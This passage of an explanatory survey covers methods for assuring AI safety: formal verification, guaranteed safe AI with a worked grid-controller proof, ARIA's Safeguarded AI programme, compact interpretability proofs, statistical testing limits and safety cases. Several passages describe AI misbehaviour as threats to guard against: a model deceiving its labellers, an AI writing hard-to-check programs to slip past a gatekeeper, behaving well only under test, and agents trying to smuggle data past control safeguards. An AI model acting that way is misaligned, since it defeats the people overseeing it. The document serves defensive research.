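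Smoothing and DP-SGD depend mainly on the software sampling and adding noise correctly, which the developer can ensure. Conformal prediction depends on future data resembling past data, which nobody controls. The robustness and privacy guarantees are therefore more dependable, but they reduce accuracy and require more computation. The main drawback of conformal prediction is that it produces longer lists of possible answers.

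This kind of guarantee can cover a few properties that people want of advanced AI, including resistance to planted training data and the stability of a controller with few inputs. Under differential privacy with ε = 2, a single malicious training sequence can make any given behaviour at most 7.4 times as probable, plus δ, but the bound is too weak to be useful against an attacker who plants a hundred. For controllers, two tools in the 2026 competition settled all 80 questions about whether a small network keeps a simulated drone stable, although the simulation was itself a neural network that only approximates the physics.

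These methods suit language less well. One of the competition's benchmarks concerns chatbots that should recognize when a user asks for medical advice or asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers generated paraphrases of each question and converted each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around each group of paraphrases and asked whether a classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside it. The leading tools settled all 1,080 cases, and in 662 of them the classifier failed somewhere in the box. But a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence, so a failure may be harmless. Users can also phrase a question in ways that fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the much larger language model that turns sentences into numbers.

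Attacks on chatbots raise the same difficulty. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions can rewrite the whole request, so a guarantee about small changes doesn't help. The model should refuse every request for such help, however the user words it, but nobody knows how to specify that set of requests. Honesty is even harder to specify, because whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true as well as on the words. Developers can ask people to label answers as honest or deceptive and apply conformal methods to the labels. The guarantee would then cover the labellers' average verdict on questions like the ones they labelled, so a model that deceived the labellers would still satisfy it.

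## Proving properties of the system around the model

The guarantees in the previous section describe a network's outputs, but most harm depends on what happens after an output is used. In another approach, engineers put the network inside a larger system that checks each output before it takes effect. They then prove properties of that system without proving anything about the network itself.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

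Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this approach a name and a common structure. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts besides the AI:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and how uncertain those effects are.
- The *specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

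The AI can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that modelling the AI's surroundings may be easier than understanding its network, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

Their examples differ enormously in difficulty. One is translating a program from C into Rust, where the specification is that both versions behave the same, and people already know how to write much of that specification. Another is a "climate agent" that designs geoengineering schemes and verifies that they will stabilize the climate without harming ecosystems. Nobody has a world model that could support a proof of that.

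### A worked example: an electricity grid

David Dalrymple also designed a programme based on these ideas for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its intended applications included electricity grids. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a slightly better controller could save a lot of money.

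If demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz (Hz). If it falls too far, equipment disconnects and the lights go out. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for the programme, describes a simple backup controller that takes over whenever the verifier can't approve the AI's next action. An imaginary island grid is small enough for us to do the whole proof by hand.

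*World model.* Let x be the difference between the frequency and 50 Hz. Each second,

new x = x + (u + d)/100.

Here u is the surplus, in megawatts (MW), that the controller creates by adjusting power stations or disconnecting customers. The disturbance d is the forecast error, which never exceeds 10 MW in either direction.

*Specification.* The frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, so x stays between −0.5 and 0.5.

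The backup controller uses a battery that can supply or absorb up to 20 MW to push the frequency towards 50 Hz, using only as much power as it needs. If x is within 0.2 of zero, the battery brings it to zero and the disturbance then moves it by at most 0.1. If x is further out, the battery brings it 0.2 closer to zero and the disturbance pushes it back out by at most 0.1. The backup therefore always keeps the frequency within the permitted band.

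A neural network proposes u, and the verifier approves it only if x + u/100 is between −0.4 and 0.4, a range that leaves room for the worst disturbance. Otherwise the backup acts.

Suppose the frequency is 49.7 Hz. If the network proposes removing 5 MW, the frequency will be at least 49.55 Hz, so the verifier allows it. Removing 20 MW could take the frequency to 49.4 Hz, so the verifier blocks it, and the battery raises the frequency to between 49.8 and 50 Hz instead.

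The proof is by induction. If the frequency is in the band now, it will be in the band a second later, whichever controller acts, so a frequency that starts in the band stays there. This holds even if the network is untrained or adversarial.

For a real grid, the proof would need a mathematical function, called a *Lyapunov function*, that serves the same purpose as the distance from 50 Hz does here. Its value must provably shrink whenever the backup is in control and the grid is far from normal. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, suggests training a neural network to produce such functions where writing one by hand is infeasible, then checking the result with a much simpler program.

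### What the grid proof assumes

The proof assumes that the frequency responds to an imbalance exactly as the equation describes, that the meter is accurate and that the battery works. It also assumes that the battery never runs out, because the model does not track its charge. A battery holding one megawatt-hour would be empty after supplying 10 MW for six minutes. If a 50 MW power station fails, the theorem no longer applies, because the disturbance is five times the assumed limit. The backup can offset less than half of it.

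Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including such failures in the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep the risk over a year below one in 10,000 with one-second steps, ε must be below about three in a trillion. Confirming that from observation alone would take roughly 30,000 years without a single model error, so ε has to be estimated from knowledge of what can go wrong.

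They also suggest approving the AI for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal. This makes each proof easier, but the risk accumulates with each renewal. If each hourly approval has an independent one in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 58%.

### HACMS, a precedent without AI

The best precedent is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme of the 2010s. Its teams built software for drones, helicopters and cars, and proved that important parts of it met their specifications. One such part was seL4, a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. DARPA then had professional hackers attack the vehicles. Ammann reports that the verified components withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a manned helicopter. In one exercise, the attackers began with control of a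 camera's software and could not reach the flight controls.

This is good evidence that proving properties of software can stop real attackers. It is weaker evidence for the whole guaranteed safe AI proposal, because the HACMS specifications concerned events inside a computer, such as which program may write to which part of memory, and did not require a model of the weather or the pilot.

Even these proofs depend on assumptions about the physical world. The proof of seL4 assumes that memory chips keep what programs store in them, but on some chips, reading one row of memory very rapidly can change the contents of the next row. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through their hardware. They propose extending the proofs to the hardware, using simple devices that have physics-based proofs and reveal any failure or tampering.

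### How much of the world can be modelled?

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on electronics that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. They checked the design for every permitted input, but the result did not cover the atmosphere, the physical process of landing or a defective transistor. Software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so making it perfect would be worthwhile but would not guarantee a landing.

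Biology is much harder to model than a landing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI that verifies, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. In 2022 a team at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

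Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered such criticism in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. Ammann mainly argues that a world model has to be accurate but not exact. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature is 20, and that may be enough for the proof. The 10 MW limit in the grid example works the same way. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and possibly more.

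This answers the objection for grids, where engineers can often put limits on what may go wrong, but it works less well for people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. But a chatbot's user might respond to almost any message by doing something harmful. If the set includes every such response, the verifier can't approve anything, and if it leaves some out, the model may not be sound. In a comment on Ammann's article, Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible".

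Steve Omohundro, another co-author, replied to the DNA objection in the same discussion. He said that a biosafety board would draw up a list of allowed sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else. Nobody, he said, was proposing an automatic system to decide which sequences are safe. His version is far more feasible, but it differs from the example in the 2024 paper, where an AI assesses the risk of each sequence. It relies on the board's judgement instead of a model of the human body, and researchers would have to wait for approval of any new sequence.

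Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more generally, that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps an auditor, who can ask where the 10 MW limit came from, though an explicit assumption can still be false. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI needs to predict only the consequences of the plan it chooses, while the verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

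The proposal also includes a monitor that watches for signs that the world model is wrong and, if it finds any, hands control to the backup. Hatfield-Dodds welcomed monitoring but pointed out that it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe", which suggests safety without conditions, but a weaker criticism of the method, because the theorem has conditions and a monitor can check some of them. In the grid example, it could raise an alarm when the frequency changes faster than the model allows.

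### What the impossibility theorems rule out

A separate objection is that verification has limits even when the world model is perfect. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether to run them. A program must never perform one forbidden operation, "opening the safe", and the gatekeeper can approve a program only with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

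No such gatekeeper can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. For any gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program, we can write a program that searches for evidence that would make the gatekeeper approve that same program, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so the gatekeeper would have approved an unsafe program. The evidence therefore can't exist, and the search never ends. This means the program is safe, but the gatekeeper can never approve it.

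With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in isolation until time is up. But Pérez-Acle also proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

These are worst-case results. Among 2.2 million randomly generated programs, only 1.6% were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one that Pérez-Acle could identify. But an AI's programs are not random, and to get past the gatekeeper it could deliberately write programs that are hard to check.

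Despite the theorem, people can build systems that are easy to certify, because a gatekeeper does not have to approve every safe program. It needs a checkable set that includes everything it must allow and nothing forbidden. Linux already works this way for eBPF programs, small programs that extend its kernel, and rejects any that its checker can't prove safe. With *proof-carrying code*, whoever supplies a program must also supply the proof. The grid verifier is conservative too. At 49.7 Hz it blocks the removal of 15 MW, although this would break the limit only if the disturbance took away more than another 5 MW. The theorem does not determine how much useful work a gatekeeper has to refuse, which is the practical question.

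*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a similar limit for single decisions. It concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity, where a case's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The proof shows only that a verifier cannot prove both that a case complies and that it is this complex. Proving compliance alone may be trivial. If the policy is that answers must contain no digits, a simple scan can certify every compliant answer, however complex.

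### The Safeguarded AI programme changes direction

ARIA announced Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million over four years. Dalrymple planned the programme to answer three doubts about guaranteed safety: that nobody can specify safety for the real world, that provably safe systems could not compete, and that nobody would use them. ARIA would fund software for writing models and checking proofs, research on training AI systems that could pass the checks, and trials in areas such as energy and clinical research.

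The plan also had a political aim. Using a simplified game-theory model, Dalrymple argued that rival developers might agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers. For that to happen, the approach would have to reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled that he was expecting to turn down every applicant when ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" General-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon be able to do what the specialized research was meant to do. ARIA moved the money to the tools for modelling and proof.

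ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA explains on the mid-2026 version of its *Safeguarded AI* web page that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director.

Ammann's plan of May 2026 gives two reasons for the new direction: AI had progressed faster than expected, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. The second reason weakens the original idea more, because a gatekeeper protects nobody from an AI that someone else runs without one. Neither reason shows that gatekeepers fail technically. ARIA cancelled the funding round that would have tested them most directly,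 though Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems such as energy and transport.

The change moved the programme towards work that its critics already supported. Hatfield-Dodds had called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" but supported using AI to produce verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Verified software is still relevant to AI safety, because a developer that cannot protect its computers cannot stop others from stealing its models and running them without safeguards.

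### AI-written proofs and the cost of verification

The main obstacle to verified software has been the effort it takes. The original proof of seL4, published in 2009, covered about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, nearly half of which went into general-purpose tools. Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size.

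AI can reduce the work of proving without having to be trusted. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is mechanical, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. If an AI produces a wrong proof, the checker rejects it. Automatic checking also makes proofs useful for training. They have to cover every case in the specification, whereas a program can pass a set of tests by handling only the cases tested.

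The method has worked in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, by writing proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. AI systems have since written machine-checked proofs of research results.

For software, the need is clearer than the evidence. Ammann cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit on its own, which would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Proving that much code correct would take about 20 person-years at the rate achieved for seL4, excluding the work of building general tools. Most programs are easier to verify than a microkernel, but people writing proofs by hand still could not keep up with code produced this way.

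ARIA is now testing whether AI can close this gap for large systems. By December 2026, it was inviting teams through its *Safeguarded AI* page to build security software with machine-checked proofs, using AI for proofs that would otherwise be infeasible. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each finished system. ARIA calls it a hypothesis that this approach can make strong cyber defence practical at scale. At that point, it had not yet announced the winners of its first call.

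### The burden moves to the specification

The specification for the island grid covers only frequency. When power is short, the network could satisfy the specification by disconnecting the hospital, and the verifier would approve because the frequency stays in the band. A better proof would not reveal the problem, since the proof is already correct. Ammann argues more generally that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine.

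A more general definition of harm does not remove the difficulty. A sample specification in Dalrymple's 2024 plan requires a probability below one in 10,000 that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Someone still has to define "harmed" and choose the limit. The specification also doesn't count harm that the AI could have prevented, so a controller that let a blackout continue could satisfy it.

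AI can help write specifications, but a proof checker cannot verify that they match what people meant. At the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. A mistranslation could have led to a valid proof of the wrong statement. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest automating this step. They would accept a formal statement as a correct translation if an AI can prove it and it is as useful as the original in other proofs. This test may work for textbook theorems, which are true if translated correctly, but it works poorly for safety specifications, because leaving out a requirement makes a specification easier to satisfy.

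They also propose using AI to infer what old software is supposed to do and then write a verified replacement. If the old program rounds bills incorrectly, the inferred specification might require the replacement to make the same mistake.

They also suggest, more promisingly, having AI look for cases in which two draft specifications disagree. For the grid, it might find that one draft lets the controller cut off the hospital and the other does not. People would still have to decide which customers should lose power first.

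## Predictive theory and testing in place of proof

Nobody has a specification for most of what people want from a language model, so nobody can prove that a model meets one. Developers and researchers therefore also rely on methods that predict what usually happens or measure what happened, without claiming to cover every case.

### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that theorists should aim to predict average behaviour accurately instead of proving rigorous worst-case bounds. The paper calls this programme *learning mechanics*, by analogy with physics. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking any molecule, and learning mechanics aims to predict averages over a network's weights and data in the same way. These predictions can turn out false, but they are about the networks people actually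 train.

The best-known example is the *scaling law*. Within a family of similar models, the loss on new data falls as a power of the computation C spent on training:

loss = a·C^(−b),

where a and b come from fitting small training runs. Suppose the loss is 4.00 with one unit of computation and 3.57 with ten. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the loss by about 0.89, so the formula predicts 3.19 with 100 units and 2.84 with 1,000. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and the number of weights. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of an expensive run before paying for it.

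Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponent b from the data and the network's design. The law is an observed regularity, with no proof that it holds beyond the sizes people have tried.

The loss also gives little information about particular behaviours, because it is an average. Suppose that at one token in a million, a model either starts to refuse a dangerous request or starts to comply. If a change in training cuts the probability of refusal there from 99% to 1%, the loss on that token rises by 4.6 nats, but the average loss rises by less than 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a scaling curve.

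The other example concerns settings such as the step size, which take too much computation to tune on a large model. In an ordinary network, the best step size falls as the layers get wider, so a value tuned on a small model is wrong for a large one. With Adam, this happens because each update moves every weight by roughly the step size, and a hidden unit adds up the contributions of all n units in the layer below. If most of the changes push this sum in the same direction, the sum changes by an amount proportional to n times the step size. Dividing the step size by the width keeps that change constant as the layers get wider.

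In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu introduced the *maximal update parameterization*, or μP, a set of such rules for step sizes and starting weights. If the best step size for hidden layers of 256 units is 0.004, μP gives 0.000125 for layers of 8,192 units. Simon and colleagues show results from a 2022 experiment in which transformers of different widths had nearly the same best step size before scaling under μP.

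The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks, so it doesn't fully explain why hyperparameters transfer between models of practical widths. But developers can test whether they do on a few models of intermediate size, while many worst-case bounds can't be checked this way. Like a scaling law, μP helps developers train a model well but doesn't establish how the trained model will behave.

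Simon and colleagues hope for more than this. They argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the quantities that matter. They also answer several objections:

- *Decades of work have not produced a theory.* They reply that researchers now have far more capable networks to experiment on, and that many more people are working on the problem. This is a reason for hope, but it isn't a result.
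- *What matters is a model's high-level behaviour, and this theory is too fine-grained to describe it.* They largely concede this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and think all three are necessary.
- *AI will understand itself before people do.* They expect human experts to remain involved, and add that people need a theory they can follow if they are to oversee AI. The second point holds even if AI systems make the discoveries.

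The benefit for safety therefore depends mostly on connecting the theory to a network's internal mechanisms, and that work has barely begun.

### Proofs built from interpretability

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to identify the algorithm that a trained network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs would prove how accurate it is. A *compact proof* uses an explanation of the model to prove a bound on its accuracy with less computation.

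In this case, the attention layer gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and then copies the numbers it attends to. If the input contains 60 and 55, 60 gets nearly 500 times as much weight as 55.

Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that success on simple inputs implies success on more complicated ones. For example, the model must be right about (17, 5, 60, 42) if it is right about every simpler sequence that has 60 as its largest number, ends in 42, and contains only one other value, either 17 or 5. Shorter proofs group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst about each group.

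| Method of proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain, because a proof has to cover the case where its effects combine in the worst possible way. Ten thousand random errors of size 1 typically add up to about 100, but in the worst case they add up to 10,000. With the simplest treatment of the unexplained part, some of the proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

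*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the method to networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, and got informative bounds for most of them. In one example, a proof based on one explanation guaranteed 100% accuracy, while one based on a rival explanation guaranteed 0%. Compact proofs can therefore also test how good an explanation is.

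People had to write each of these proofs for a particular model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to automate this with a *crosscoder*, a second network that represents the activity of many layers with one list of features. The errors still build up, because at each layer the bound multiplies the error so far by the layer's Lipschitz constant and adds a new error. If the constant is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10. For a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for single layers of one type but vacuous for the whole model.

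Even the features can mislead an auditor. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about cultivating a pathogen. After a small change in wording, the most active features described workplace culture instead. In GPT-2's worst-affected layer, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only eight or nine of the 20 most active features unchanged. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of such replacements.

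Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how far the network that extracts the features can depart from the model it describes. Retraining that network reduced the limit by about 90% at one layer of GPT-2. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. The proofs cover one layer at a time, because current verifiers cannot follow a set of rewordings through the whole model.

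Gross and colleagues suggested estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that helped fund their work, has since tried something similar. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The method carries an approximate description of the distribution of activations from layer to layer. For a single ReLU unit whose input follows a standard normal distribution, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling to within about 0.001 would take some 340,000 samples.

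In some tests the method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. This would be valuable for catastrophic failures, which sampling almost never finds. But the tests used networks with random weights and random inputs. A language model has trained weights, and nobody can write down the distribution of its inputs, so developers still have to run it to estimate its failure rate.

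### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = −3.00.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p = 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million clean trials. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. (Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate, would give a limit about 700 times higher for the same clean run.)

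A chatbot's developer can run three million trials, but some systems need to be far more reliable. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers flight software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Its average time to failure must be about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

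The requirement is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and later repairs achieve less. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the average time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repair.

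Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on how much evidence people can collect. They said they had never proposed a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, though people often cite their earlier work for one. They noted that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. But testers then have to worry about whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers is right.

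That worry applies strongly to language models, because another model often grades their answers. If the grader detects only one failure in five, three million trials without a reported failure show only that the failure rate is below five in a million, rather than below one in a million.

### When use differs from the tests

Like Hoeffding's inequality, the 3/n rule assumes i.i.d. trials, and tests of similar prompts are not independent. Suppose a developer tests 3,000 prompts in 1,000 wordings each. If the model fails on whole topics rather than particular wordings, these tests are closer to 3,000 independent trials than to three million, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about one in 1,000.

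A change in use can do more damage. Suppose a model always fails against a certain attack, which appears in one test prompt in 100 million. Three million trials have only a 3% chance of including it. If attackers discover the attack and it grows to 1% of requests, the model will fail at 10,000 times the highest rate that seemed consistent with the test.

Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. A program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. AI adds a further difficulty, because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only when tested, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal this.

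### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. The argument specifies the use and conditions because "no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions", as the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) puts it. The writer divides the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with whatever evidence suits it.

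A safety case for the island grid in the previous section would combine proof, tests and argument. Past records can support the proof's 10 MW limit on forecast errors, and tests can support its assumption that the battery works. Engineers would still have to argue that the specification covers every important hazard.

*A sketch of an AI control safety case*, which Tomek Korbak, Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in January 2025, does this for a hypothetical AI agent that works inside an AI company. The main claim is that the agent will not smuggle out sensitive information. As evidence, a team of testers builds models that try to smuggle information out of an imitation of the company's systems, and measures how often they get past the safeguards. The developer must then argue that the testers' models tried as skilfully as the real agent could, that the safeguards work at least as well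 in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

This is a better test than waiting for an agent to misbehave by chance, because it doesn't assume the agent is benign. Its weakest point is the claim about skill, which becomes harder to support as agents become more capable than the people testing them.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that confidence in the claims made in dependability cases should be treated formally, because those claims are rarely certain. Even a small doubt can have a large effect. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure that a shutdown system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, but can say nothing about how it performs if that is false. The chance that it fails on its next use could then be as high as about 1%. Evidence for a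 lower failure rate would hardly change this figure unless it also made the reviewer more confident.

### What laws and companies require

US state laws on advanced AI require documents and reports rather than mathematical proofs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, also requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised much more easily than judge whether those tests resemble real use.

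Companies also base decisions on test results. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because internal evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI acted without having shown that the model was dangerous, which put the burden of proof on the developer.

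OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It delayed some larger runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Repeated bad behaviour in a test is enough to justify holding a model back. If a later model passes the same tests, that is weaker evidence that it behaves well, especially if its developers used the earlier failures to train it.
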